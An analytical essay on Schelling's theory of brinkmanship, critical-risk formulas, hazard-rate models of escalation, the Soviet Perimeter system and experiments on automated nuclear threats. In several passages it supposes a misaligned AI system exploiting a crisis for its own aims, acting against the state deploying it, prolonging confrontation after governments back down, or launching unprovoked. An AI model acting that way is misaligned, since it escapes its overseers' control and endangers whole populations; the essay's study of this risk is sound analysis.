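# Random Accident Risk and Goal-Directed AI Initiative in Brinkmanship

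## Brinkmanship and the threat that leaves something to chance

Brinkmanship is the practice of coercing a rival by raising a shared risk of disaster until one side gives way. Scholars mostly use the word for nuclear crises, in which two states that could destroy each other dispute something less than survival, such as access to a city or missiles in a third country. Most later writers build on or argue with the theory of the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) defined brinkmanship as deliberately creating a recognizable risk of war that the state creating it does not completely control. He called this a threat that leaves something to chance, because the threatener does not fully control whether it is carried out. He developed the idea further in *Arms and Influence* (1966).

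In Schelling's account, the element of chance comes mostly from accidents, panic and confusion, which happen regardless of what anyone would gain from a war. An AI system with its own aims would be a different source of risk. It might use a crisis to pursue those aims, act against the state that deploys it, or continue the confrontation after both governments have backed down. Does Schelling's reasoning still hold when some of the danger comes from such a system?

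Governments in a crisis act through agents, which may be humans or AI systems. An agent's principal is the state or person on whose behalf it ought to act. A misaligned system is an AI system whose aims differ from those of the state or developer that deploys it.

### The credibility problem

In the 1950s and early 1960s, strategists foresaw a time when the United States and the Soviet Union could each absorb a full nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. This ability seems to give a state enormous influence, because it can inflict losses that outweigh anything its rival could gain from war, but using it would bring the same ruin on the user. No sane leader carries out a threat that destroys his own country, and the rival knows this, so the threat sounds like a bluff. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, asks why the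 two capabilities do not cancel out if each side can make the other's losses outweigh any gain.

In "The Art of Commitment", the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling observed that nobody doubts a country's readiness to defend its own soil. When Churchill promised that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had first calculated whether the policy was worthwhile. Doubts begin roughly at the national boundary, when a country threatens to fight for others. Frenchmen, for example, wondered whether the United States would launch missiles at Russia to defend France.

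One remedy is to seem reckless. Schelling retold a story from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which the London police leave a chemist alone because he carries explosive in his jacket and they believe he would set it off. Schelling thought that a government that has to appear responsible in the rest of its foreign policy could not keep up such an act forever. Another remedy is to make one's own retreat impossible, so that the enemy has to decide whether to force a clash. This can work for a garrison on an island, but it is much harder to do with a threat of national suicide, because the rival will keep expecting the threatener to reconsider and find a way out.

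### Threatening a risk instead of a war

Schelling's solution was to threaten a risk of war. A leader who would never choose certain catastrophe may well choose a one-in-a-hundred chance of it, and a rival can believe that he would.

A threat such as "I may attack, depending on how I feel at the time" is weak because the decision is still open, and the rival will expect the threatener to decide against ruin. "War may come of this, and I cannot be sure of preventing it" is stronger. The uncertainty has to come from something outside the threatener's control, such as a false alarm or a misunderstanding between governments.

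Schelling pictured two climbers tied together above a chasm, one of whom wants the other to give in. Threatening to jump is useless, since the jumper would die too. But Schelling described the brink as a curved slope, irregular and steeper toward the bottom, rather than a sharp edge where a climber can stand firmly and decide whether to jump. On this slope, a climber may slip despite his best efforts and drag the other down with him. By walking a few steps down, he makes death more likely for both, and the other doesn't have to wonder whether he would take that risk, because he is already taking it.

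Between states, escalation is the equivalent of walking down the slope: a step that raises the level of violence or danger in a confrontation. Schelling argued that even a small war frightens a great power, both because of the losses it inflicts directly and because it might grow into a general war that neither side wants. A force too weak to win locally can therefore still deter if fighting it would be dangerous enough.

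Schelling made this argument to President Kennedy in a memorandum during the 1961 crisis over West Berlin, which the West could not hold by conventional means. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a critical essay on Schelling's legacy, recounts the memorandum. Schelling advised that if the United States fired nuclear weapons at all, it should choose their number and targets for the risk they conveyed and treat the destruction as incidental. Paul Nitze, a senior defense official, objected that three weapons would draw six in reply, and those six would draw twelve, until one side decided to seize the advantage of striking first. This is a serious objection to the plan but less damaging to the theory, since Schelling expected the possibility of such a sequence to frighten Moscow. Nitze mainly doubted that anyone could keep that possibility small.

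The essay also points out a conflict in Schelling's work. In the same years, he and Morton Halperin were writing about arms control and looking for ways to make an unwanted war less likely, but brinkmanship requires some danger. Schelling saw at least part of the difficulty, writing that putting too much safety into a threat may degrade it.

How a state uses the danger depends on whether it wants to deter or compel its rival. Deterrence uses a threat to keep a rival from starting something. Compellence, Schelling's term, uses a threat to make a rival do something or stop doing it. A deterrent threat can remain in place indefinitely, like a minefield. A compellent threat usually has to be under way before anyone believes it, and the pressure has to continue until the rival complies. A state can't apply this pressure by starting a certain disaster, because that would leave nothing to bargain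 over, but it can create a small risk that continues from week to week. Schelling loosely compared a 1 percent weekly chance of enormous disaster to a weekly loss of 1 percent of what the disaster would destroy. He also described two people in a rowing boat. Saying "row, or I'll drown us both" doesn't convince the other person, but rocking the boat does. The risk must stay modest, or the boat may capsize before the other person can pick up the oars.

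Both kinds of threat need a matching assurance. "One more step and I shoot" can stop a man only if he believes that stopping will keep him from being shot.

### Critical risk

How far down the slope will a state go? Suppose that it stands firm in a dispute over a prize worth V to it. With probability q the crisis ends in disaster, which costs it D. With probability 1 − q the rival gives way and the state takes the prize. Conceding is worth 0. The expected value of standing firm is then

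(1 − q)V − qD

and the state prefers to stand firm as long as this does not fall below 0. Solving for q gives

q ≤ V / (V + D).

The right-hand side is the state's critical risk, the highest probability of disaster that it will accept rather than concede.

In an example with invented numbers, one state values the prize at 10 and disaster at −100, so its critical risk is 10/110, or 9.1 percent. Its rival values disaster the same but the prize at 20, so it will accept a risk of up to 20/120, or 16.7 percent. If the risk reaches 12 percent, the state with less at stake would rather concede and its rival would rather hold out, so the first state gives way.

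Schelling's risk of 1 percent a week converts these ceilings into time limits. The accumulated chance of disaster is 8.6 percent after nine weeks and 9.6 percent after ten. Counting from the first day, the less interested state should therefore be ready to hold out for at most nine weeks, while its rival could hold out for eighteen.

Powell calls the same quantity a state's resolve, and his version allows for backing down to carry a loss of its own. If that loss is S, the critical risk becomes (V + S)/(V + D). A loss of 5 from conceding raises the less interested state's critical risk from 9.1 to 13.6 percent, even though it values the prize no more than before.

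Powell also found that there is no crisis if both states know which has the higher ceiling on risk. The less resolute state can see that its rival will outlast it, so it gains nothing by running any risk. Crises come from uncertainty, when each side thinks it may well be the more resolute and pushes on in the hope that the other will quit. Powell compares this to an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. The higher bidder wins the prize, but both bidders bear risk equal to the lower bid, because the crisis ends when the first of them drops out.

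In such an auction, a prudent state stops well short of the most risk it would accept. In one of Powell's worked cases, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 percent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent. Holding out longer would make the rival somewhat more likely to quit first, but it would also raise the chance of catastrophe. The theory therefore predicts the reluctance to take risks that leaders show in real crises, which critics often hold against it. Powell cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's finding that, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, leading officials believed nuclear war could come without either side deliberately choosing it, accepted some risk of it, and consciously manipulated that risk to put pressure on the Soviet Union.

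*'We Haven't Got But One More Day'* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2019) gives a less comfortable account of the same crisis. Using a game-theoretic model with parameters based on narrative histories, it finds that the probability of nuclear war rose as high as 60 percent within the thirteen days. By the formula above, a state that loses nothing by conceding would accept that much risk only if it valued the prize at one and a half times the harm from the disaster, which is hard to believe of a nuclear war. The paper's explanation is that both sides lost control of the risk. The 60 percent figure depends on how one turns historical narratives into numbers, and other choices might well yield a lower one. Whatever the figure, it is useful to distinguish the risk a state intends to run from the risk it actually runs.

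### What the result takes for granted

The formula does not specify where the risk comes from. Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), think that Schelling's account of its source leaves out the people. Accidents do happen in a crisis, but unless somebody has built a doomsday machine, a leader must still choose how to respond to them. When Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission, Kennedy still had to decide what to do. Pauly and McDermott therefore attribute much of the uncertainty to human temperament, since neither side can be sure that a frightened or humiliated leader will choose sensibly. The formula still applies, because a rival has to reckon with q whether it arises from a faulty radar or from a president's anger. But it does rely on assumptions about how q and the disaster itself behave.

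This account of brinkmanship assumes that disaster is equally bad for both sides. In the example, one state was bolder only because it cared more about the prize. If its loss from disaster were also doubled, its critical risk would fall to 20/220, or 9.1 percent again, and its advantage would disappear. Such differences between two governments are manageable, because each can use its own loss in the formula. But if a participant does not count war as a loss, D is 0 and its critical risk is 100 percent, so it would accept any danger in pursuit of its prize. Brinkmanship is a contest in fear, so it may work differently when a misaligned AI system takes part and has nothing to fear from war, or even stands to gain from it.

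Conceding also has to end the risk. Schelling's ideal instrument was a little box with a roulette wheel inside that would spin once a day, setting off total war if the wrong combination came up, until the rival met the demand. In his more realistic cases, compliance may only reduce the danger, but the pressure always depends on the rival's being able to reduce the danger by complying. The 0 that the formula assigns to conceding depends on this too. The residual risk is the chance of disaster that remains after one or both sides have backed down. If it is large, a state that gives up the prize gets little safety in return and has little reason to concede.

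Finally, the risk has to rise with the steps that the states take. Schelling described the Soviet Union as facing a danger that grew when it pressed other countries and shrank when it relaxed. This connection lets states use danger as pressure. It also lets each side learn about the other, because a state that keeps taking steps that raise the risk shows how much it cares. An AI system with aims of its own could raise the danger when neither government had moved, or keep it low until a moment that suited the system. If the system's choices affected the danger as much as the governments' choices did, it is unclear what either government could still learn from the danger, or whether either could still reduce it.

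## Where Schelling's chance came from

Schelling had to explain why the probability of disaster, q, would be above zero when neither government wanted a war. In a passage of *The Strategy of Conflict* that Pauly and McDermott quote, he traced the uncertainty to accidents, the influence of third parties, imperfections in the machinery of decision, and processes that nobody entirely understands. Elsewhere in the book he mentioned panic, madness, false alarms, misreadings of the enemy's intentions, launch authority delegated to subordinates, and mischief.

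Schelling's list mixes purposeless failures, such as a broken radar, with deliberate acts, such as someone making mischief. Most of the items are undirected risks, meaning chances of disaster that do not depend on what anyone would gain from it, and later theorists have tended to treat the whole list this way.

### False alarms and failing organisations

During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States hastily set up early-warning radars facing south. Pauly and McDermott, drawing on Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), write that these radars tended to report ballistic missiles that did not exist, and that the crisis produced several false missile warnings. Leaders who mostly fear missing a real attack will accept more false alarms. If each side also suspects the other of planning to strike first, a false alarm gives leaders a reason to launch.

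Nobody in this story wanted a war, but the false alarms were still linked to the crisis, since the Americans had turned radars toward Cuba because of the missiles there. The danger therefore rose with the confrontation, as brinkmanship requires.

Sagan studied the organisations that handle nuclear weapons, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents". In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, accidents will happen eventually, however careful the staff are. Complex means that parts affect each other in ways the operators do not foresee, and tightly coupled means that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. In October 1962 an American U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters that took off to meet it carried nuclear-tipped air-to-air missiles because standard alert procedures called for them. In Pauly and McDermott's view, such procedures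 raised the danger beyond what the leaders intended.

In 1969, President Nixon tried to appear dangerous, and the air force added a real risk of accident. He wanted North Vietnam to believe that he might do anything to end the Vietnam War, so he ordered eighteen B-52 bombers with thermonuclear weapons to fly toward Soviet airspace, turn away at the last minute and loiter nearby. One base used untrained crews to load the bombers, and two of the aircraft flew so close to each other that an air force report later called the operation unsafe. Nguyen Co Thach, then a North Vietnamese vice minister, recalled that his government saw through the performance because American troops were steadily leaving and Nixon's stick was getting smaller. The near-collision seems to have given Nixon no leverage.

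### Escalation that nobody planned

Unlike an accident, which nobody orders, inadvertent escalation starts with an action that a government ordered but whose consequences it did not foresee or want. Barry Posen set out the main example in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), and Schram summarises it in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025). In a long conventional war, one state attacks the other's communications and command posts to win on the battlefield. The victim may need the same equipment to control its nuclear forces. Seeing that it is losing its ability to retaliate, it may take drastic steps while it still can.

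This is harder to describe as chance, because the victim chooses to escalate out of fear of losing its deterrent. But it does not want the nuclear war that may follow. Posen thought leaders were highly likely to respond to attacks on their nuclear forces, but he allowed that some might ignore them, so the attacker cannot know in advance what its raid will lead to.

In "The Manipulation of Risk", the third chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling argued that war can result from an unpredictable process of diplomatic commitment as well as from military accidents. If one government publicly promises to protect a city and its rival publicly promises to take it, each new promise makes retreat harder, and neither side knows at what point the other will find retreat impossible.

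In the earlier example, a loss of 5 from conceding raised the less interested state's critical risk to 13.6 percent. If its rival has also made a promise and would lose 5 by breaking it, the rival's critical risk rises from 16.7 to 20.8 percent. Both states will now accept more risk before they concede, even though no machine has failed.

### Why long, even wars are the dangerous ones

The longer a conflict lasts, the more opportunities there are for errors and misjudgments. Schram builds a formal model on this observation. A defender chooses how large a conventional force to field, and a challenger then decides whether to challenge it over something that matters to both but threatens neither's survival. If challenged, the defender either gives way or fights. The defender's chance of winning a conventional war, p, rises with the size of its force.

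Schram describes how the fighting ends using hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. A nuclear exchange has a constant hazard rate n. A conventional victory for either side has the rate a/(p(1 − p)), where a is a constant. Since p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, evenly matched wars end slowly and lopsided ones end fast. Most of the research that Schram cites on the duration of wars supports this pattern, though he notes a study that does not. The probability that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is

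n / (n + a/(p(1 − p))).

The following figures use invented values, n = 0.02 and a = 0.1, with time in months.

| Defender's chance of winning, p | Expected length of war | Chance of a nuclear ending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 months | 4.8% |
| 0.7 | 2.0 months | 4.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 months | 1.8% |

In each row, the chance of a nuclear ending is n multiplied by the expected length of the war. The results are the same whether the defender's chance of winning is 10 percent or 90 percent, because a war that the defender quickly loses is also short. A defender who fears nuclear escalation can therefore reduce the danger by sending either far more troops or far fewer.

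This conclusion differs from Powell's later work, in which adding conventional forces always raises the risk of escalation, so nuclear danger leads to restraint. Schram thinks Powell's version fits the Kargil War of 1999 between India and Pakistan but not the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956. In Hungary, 30,000 Soviet troops surrounded Budapest and crushed the revolution in about eight days, despite the possibility of Western intervention. Schram suggests Moscow may have used so much force partly to avoid a long confrontation that could turn nuclear. His evidence includes Khrushchev's later remark to his son that the Americans possibly had no time to intervene. This is thin support, since the remark is about why Washington stayed out and does not show why Moscow moved so fast. Schram also says there are many reasons to end a revolution quickly.

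In the model, nuclear risk can also weaken the state that hopes to benefit from it. Let v be the value of the prize to each side, c the cost of fighting per month and N the loss from a nuclear exchange. The defender is willing to fight only if p is at least 1 − av/(c + nN), and the challenger prefers to stay out only if p is at least av/(c + nN). Deterrence requires p to reach the higher of these two thresholds.

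Suppose again, with invented values, that a = 0.1, c = 1 and N = 25. If the prize is worth 9 to each side and there is no nuclear risk, the defender needs a 90 percent chance of winning to deter the challenger. With a nuclear risk n of 0.02, it needs only 60 percent, because the added danger frightens the challenger. If the prize is worth only 4, the same risk raises the requirement from 60 to 73 percent, because the challenger was already easy to discourage and the difficulty is making the defender willing to fight. Schram uses this reasoning to explain why nuclear danger helped the West protect Berlin but would have been a burden in Vietnam.

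Schram says that the constant rate n is higher when states are more accident-prone, have larger arsenals, fight near nuclear installations, or decentralise or automate their launch decisions. These causes do not include what anyone would gain from a nuclear exchange, so the constant rate is a precise version of undirected risk. The risk also stops when the fighting stops, so a state can end it by ending the war.

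These assumptions limit what the model can show. Neither side makes decisions once the war has begun, and Schram excludes the Cuban missile crisis because its danger arose outside fighting. The constant rate is also hard to reconcile with Posen's mechanism, because a state that is losing badly may be the one whose nuclear forces come under threat, which would make n higher in lopsided wars. In the example, n would have to be about 2.8 times as high at p = 0.9 as at p = 0.5 for the short war to be as dangerous as the long one. Nobody knows whether the difference is that large, so the claim that decisive wars are safer depends on an untested assumption.

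### Whether leaders lose control

The rate n is the frequency of incidents multiplied by the probability that each one leads to a nuclear exchange. If there are 0.4 incidents a month and each has a one-in-twenty chance of leading to an exchange, n is 0.02 a month. Machinery and routine strongly affect how often incidents happen. Whether an incident leads to war depends largely on the people who decide how to respond to it, and critics of Schelling have mostly argued about that probability.

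In a 1985 article that Pauly and McDermott discuss, Powell objects that this risk may be close to zero. If both sides can retaliate after any attack, a leader who has suffered a limited strike still has no good reason to start an all-out war, since his own country would be destroyed. Each limited step should therefore stay limited. However many radars failed, all-out war would still require someone to act irrationally, and if that is implausible, nothing has been left to chance.

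Pauly and McDermott emphasize temperament, since a frightened or angry leader may well make an irrational choice. In their account, Schelling's slope is more like a cliff with ledges. A climber who slips lands on a ledge, perhaps injured, and decides whether to climb back up or go further down. Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, and an American cruiser shot down an Iranian one in 1988. Neither led to nuclear war, so an accident does not determine what happens next.

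Pauly and McDermott identify three ways in which chance enters a crisis despite leaders' power to choose. One is an accident, after which a leader decides how to react. Another is a failure of self-control, in which a leader makes the decision himself but acts out of panic or on a false warning. During the Yom Kippur War of 1973, for example, the Soviet ambassador told Henry Kissinger that people in Moscow had become so angry that they wanted to send troops. An ambassador has reasons to say this whether or not it is true, so it is better evidence that governments use anger in bargaining than that anger drives their decisions. Some of the psychology that Pauly and McDermott cite also comes from studies of hormones in fights and competitions, which are very different from a decision to launch.

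The third way is a loss of control over others. If a government has delegated launch authority, or if someone acts without permission, the leader may have no choice. This answers Powell differently, because a leader can be rational even if his subordinates are not. Limited war belongs here too, since the enemy also decides whether to escalate. Pauly and McDermott add that leaders tend to see the other side as more united than it is. One officer's unauthorised act may therefore look like his government's policy.

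A more fundamental doubt concerns the history. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), a roundtable on the article of the same name, opens with an argument that Trachtenberg made at the end of the Cold War. Strategists had come to believe that leaders can lose control of events and stumble into a great war, and Trachtenberg argued that this belief rested to an extraordinary degree on one episode, the crisis of July 1914. He found little basis for the claims that military plans had overwhelmed the statesmen that summer. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up trying to keep the peace and let events take their course, which Trachtenberg called an "abdication of control" rather than a loss of it. Trachtenberg also worried that talk of impersonal forces lets politicians escape responsibility, and that the prospect of being held responsible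 helps to keep them careful.

Hymans and colleagues note that other scholars dispute Trachtenberg's reading of 1914. Even if he is right, brinkmanship can work as long as leaders believe that events might escape their control. His own research on Cuba found that American officials did believe this in 1962. Their fear could have made them cautious even if the actual danger was smaller than they thought. Leaders can also underestimate the danger. People at the top of hierarchies tend to overestimate their control, and an overconfident leader may take a risk that he would have refused had he understood it.

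Joshua Rovner, another contributor to the roundtable, suggests that these threats may not matter much, neither giving a state leverage nor causing escalation. Pauly and McDermott agree in principle but find the net effect unclear. Janice Gross Stein points to the war in Ukraine, where the United States answered Russian nuclear threats by warning of a severe conventional response if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon. Washington was trying to influence Moscow by making its own behaviour more predictable, which is close to the opposite of leaving something to chance. Pauly and McDermott concede that this restraint seems to have brought some stability, but say luck may have helped.

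The critics have shown that accidents alone cannot explain how a nuclear war would start, but not that the risk is negligible. A confused or frightened leader could still start a war without wanting one, and neither government fully controls that danger.

### What the two sides share

Writers on brinkmanship call the risk "shared", which can mean that disaster would harm both sides, that both can raise the risk, or that neither would profit from disaster.

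Disaster would harm both sides as long as each can retaliate after being attacked. Matthew Kroenig argues that a state with a superior arsenal will accept more risk, because it can destroy some of its rival's weapons and limit the damage to itself. Pauly and McDermott reply that its weapons may not be able to do this, and that the rival may act first when it sees the threat. Unequal losses change each side's critical risk, but both still have reason to fear disaster unless one can disarm the other.

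The two governments are only roughly equal in their ability to raise the risk. Either can mobilise forces, put them on higher alert or send them closer to the enemy. Schelling thought that a fighter jet buzzing another aircraft was the purest real example of a threat that leaves something to chance. But a state that delegates control to its officers can create this kind of danger more easily than one that keeps tight central control. In Schram's model, only the defender chooses its forces, and he acknowledges that some of his results might not hold if the challenger could also arm.

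In all these models, neither government gains from disaster. A nuclear exchange is a loss for both players in Schram's model and in the formula for critical risk. A faulty radar or a lost pilot has nothing to gain either. But other people who can affect the danger may. Schelling's own list included mischief and the influence of third parties, and Pauly and McDermott recognise that in such cases someone other than the leader makes the decision. That person may have reasons of his own, as some officers have had.

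A constant hazard rate cannot represent someone who wants a war and waits for the right moment. Suppose there are still 0.4 incidents a month, but a saboteur causes them and times each one for when the other side is most likely to misread it. If the chance that an incident leads to a nuclear exchange rises from one in twenty to one in four, n rises from 0.02 to 0.10. In an evenly matched war, the chance of a nuclear ending then rises from 4.8 to 20 percent.

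## Accident, automatic response and initiative

A saboteur who waits for the most dangerous moment differs from a faulty radar because he acts on what he expects to happen next. He would drop the plan if war stopped serving his purpose, but the radar would keep producing false alarms no matter who stood to gain. This difference does not affect the formula for critical risk, but it matters to a government trying to predict how the danger will change.

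The saboteur differs from the radar because the saboteur would have acted differently if the act's prospects, or what the saboteur stood to gain, had been different.

An accident is a harmful event that nobody chose, such as a collision between bombers or a false warning. It does not depend on the rewards of war. An automatic response is an action that follows a fixed rule once something triggers it, so it depends on the trigger and not on the expected consequences. Initiative is action that a system or agent chooses because it serves an aim, so it changes when the expected consequences change.

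A trigger is something that has already happened, while prospects are what is likely to follow. A landowner who ties a gun to a wire across a path has set up an automatic response. The gun fires when anyone touches the wire, whether a poacher or the landowner's son.

Initiative does not require malice or consciousness. A chess program runs on fixed code, but its moves count as initiative because it would pick another move if its first choice let its opponent checkmate it. A leader who launches in panic, and would have done so whatever the consequences, has not shown initiative in this sense, even though he pressed the button himself.

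The question applies to each act separately, and a crisis usually involves a chain of acts. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling imagined a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. Speeding up is initiative, because the driver would not do it if he saw no chance of success. If the car then skids off the road, that is an accident, because at that speed it would have happened whatever he hoped to gain.

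### Schelling's little black box

Schelling's box with a roulette wheel inside is a clear example of a danger that does not depend on what war could achieve. Its owner tells the rival the exact probability that the box will provoke total war on any given day, and demonstrates that he cannot stop it. If the wrong combination comes up, the box provokes war without any further decision by him. The wheel supplies the chance and the mechanism supplies the automatic response, and both would work the same way even if war had become pointless.

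Schelling explained in a footnote that the more automatic the mechanism is, the less reason the rival has to test the owner's nerve, and that such a test would only prolong the danger. He also described a less automatic threat, in which a European country with a few nuclear weapons wants Soviet troops out of Hungary. Every day it sends a missile over the Soviet Union with a random device that explodes the warhead somewhere, unless Soviet defences shoot it down first. Unlike the box, this threat depends on somebody launching a missile each day, so Soviet leaders can hope that the country will lose its nerve.

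Like the rocking boat, the box must pose only a modest risk, so that the rival has time to comply. A threat may also go off by mistake although he has complied. Schelling compared this to a watchdog that bites innocent passers-by as well as intruders, and he assumed that the fiercer the dog is toward intruders, the more passers-by it bites. Let π be the probability that the device fires if the rival defies the threat, and aπ the probability that it fires although he complies. In the notation used earlier for critical risk, the threat is worth making only if

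(1 − aπ)V − aπD > 0, which means aπ < V / (V + D).

The risk of a misfire must therefore stay below the threatener's critical risk, and the rival will give way only if π exceeds his.

An automatic response that is certain to follow defiance can leave a state worse off if the machinery is unreliable. If the less interested state in the earlier example now makes the threat, its critical risk is 9.1 percent and its rival's is 16.7 percent. If a is 0.05, another invented number, a device that is certain to fire on defiance has a 5 percent chance of misfiring and is worth 4.5 to its owner. A device with a 17 percent chance of firing on defiance is enough to deter the rival, misfires less than 1 percent of the time and is worth 9.1. If a doubles to 0.1, the weaker device is still worth 8.1, but the certain device is worth −1, so the state would do better without it.

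### Doomsday machines and Perimeter

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, described an extreme form of automatic retaliation. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he imagined a "Doomsday Machine", a computer linked to enough nuclear bombs to destroy the Earth. It would set them off automatically if anyone attacked the United States, and nobody could stop it. Daniel Ellsberg, a former colleague, recalls in a passage published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW that Kahn thought he could design such a device, and that it would be fairly cheap and ready within ten years.

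Kahn did not want anyone to build the Doomsday Machine. He used it to show where orthodox thinking about nuclear war led, and he argued for some option between surrender and the end of the world. According to the Hudson Institute, he thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents and controllable. The machine does well on the first four. But a deterrent cannot easily be both inexorable and controllable, because if its owner can call it off, a rival can hope that he will.

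Stanley Kubrick borrowed the machine for his film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), whose plot combines initiative with automatic response. An American commander sends a bomber to attack the Soviet Union without the president's permission, and a single nuclear explosion triggers a Soviet doomsday machine. The Soviet leader had not yet told the world about the machine, so it could not have deterred the commander.

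The Soviet Union later built a real system that worked partly in this way, called Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* dates its entry into service to 1985. According to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Delegating Destruction* (2026), once someone had activated the system, its sensors looked for the radiation, ground shocks and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If they detected one, the system checked whether a communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. HFUnderground's wiki page *Dead Hand System*, a weak source for such a detail, adds that the system would shut down if the link worked and no further signs of attack came within perhaps 15 minutes to an hour.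 In a launch, according to Beudot, command missiles would climb thirty miles and broadcast launch codes to the surviving intercontinental missiles.

Sources differ on how many people were in the bunker. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a 2009 *Wired* report, describes one man with a launch button, while Beudot describes three duty officers. A West Hawaii Today (2012) article about Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system, refers to a handful of officers who might have to decide whether to launch.

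Perimeter was not a doomsday machine in Kahn's sense, because the officers in the bunker could decide whether to launch. Their ability to decide matters more than how many of them there were. Every step before theirs was automatic, and an officer who launched as he had practised would have been part of that automatic response. But if he asked what a launch could still achieve, with his country already in ruins, he would have shown initiative whether or not he launched.

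Dead Hand was also a poor threat, because Moscow kept it secret. Yarynich later called the secrecy utter stupidity, since such a system deters only an adversary who knows about it. It could still have caused a war. RAND used fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes, to study how Russia and the United States might inadvertently start a nuclear war. One of its three main scenarios is a false indication of attack within Dead Hand, an accident that would set off an automatic response.

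### Do automated threats work better?

Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation after a nuclear attack. A state could also use automation for brinkmanship, by automating a nuclear threat that its rival would not otherwise believe. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, gives arguments for and against this. An automatic launch leaves the rival in less doubt about what would happen, and it does not rely on a leader's willingness to carry out a ruinous threat. The rival may also lose less prestige by backing down to a machine than by losing a contest of wills. But nobody could stop a mistaken launch. An enemy might disable the system with a cyberattack or corrupted data, or a third party might trick it into firing. Johnson thinks that the nuclear powers agree, at least for now, that the danger of an accidental war outweighs any benefit from automating retaliation.

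Political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz asked whether automation makes a nuclear threat more frightening to its targets. Their reasoning resembles Schelling's. In the game of chicken, two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses, so a driver can win by visibly throwing away his steering wheel. A leader who hands a launch decision to a computer does something similar, since the prospect of ruin doesn't affect a computer's decision unless someone has programmed it to.

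In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain or elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, AI systems launch automatically when Russian early-warning systems detect such an attack. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and the chance that it would use one by mistake even if NATO did not. They also said whether they would support the attack.

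Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment on two samples of the British public and one of Members of Parliament. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the one Putin controlled.

| Sample | Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Willingness to cross the line | Chance of nuclear use by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed it, against 10.9% | More than 13 points higher |
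| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, 2024 | No significant difference: 39.1%, against 38.5% | Lower: support fell by about 9 points | No significant difference: 28.2%, against 26.3% |

The MPs' averages come from *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the study. The first public sample read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The authors dropped this sentence from the later experiments because it might have exaggerated the contrast. Each member of the public saw only one of the two threats, while the MPs saw both in random order, so the samples are not strictly comparable.

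The MPs are the most interesting group because they are closest to real decisions, and automation affected them least. On a seven-point scale of how well the threat worked, they gave the automated version 3.0 and the non-automated version 2.8. A vague warning scored 2.5, and the earlier version of the study calls the difference between it and either explicit threat "quite moderate". The effect of automation alone is smaller still. Schwartz and Horowitz say that their results are somewhat inconsistent and that the MPs' similar estimates suggest only limited incentives to automate. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a shorter article for a wider audience, says that automated threats were more credible, which is true of the public samples but not of the MPs.

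The MPs were more willing to back down even though they found the threat no more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a new technology, and that nobody can reason with a computer as they can with a person. An unprecedented machine might also give politicians a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. The experiment did not test these explanations.

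The paper also suggests that fear of accidents could help the threatener by making the target back down. This is doubtful, because the accident described in the survey happens even if NATO does not cross the line. In the first public sample, automation raised the perceived danger of defying Russia by about 12 points and of complying by about 13. Taken literally, these answers imply that complying would reduce the danger no more with the automated system than with Putin in control.

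All respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat and, in the automated version, that Russia had switched the system on. A real government would have to convince its rival of this. Schwartz and Horowitz propose doing so through tests of the system and public or private statements, and think even a partly convinced rival would find the threat somewhat more credible.

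Their argument depends on the computer being unable to consider whether a launch makes sense. A more capable AI system that weighed the consequences might hold back for the same reasons a leader would, which would bring back the credibility problem that automation was supposed to solve. It might also launch when NATO had done nothing, if its aims favoured that. Both possibilities come from initiative, so a state that wants Schelling's box has to make sure that the system it installs has none.

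### Hard cases

Suppose an AI system guarding a coast mistakes a fishing boat for a missile launcher, and a gun battery destroys the boat. The false identification is an accident if the system would have made it regardless of the consequences, and the firing is an automatic response if the battery shoots at every target the system reports. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported several American missiles that did not exist. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, suspected a fault because the system showed so few missiles and the early-warning radars had not detected them, so he reported a malfunction. If a fixed rule had made the warning trigger a Soviet launch, nobody would have checked whether the warning was plausible.

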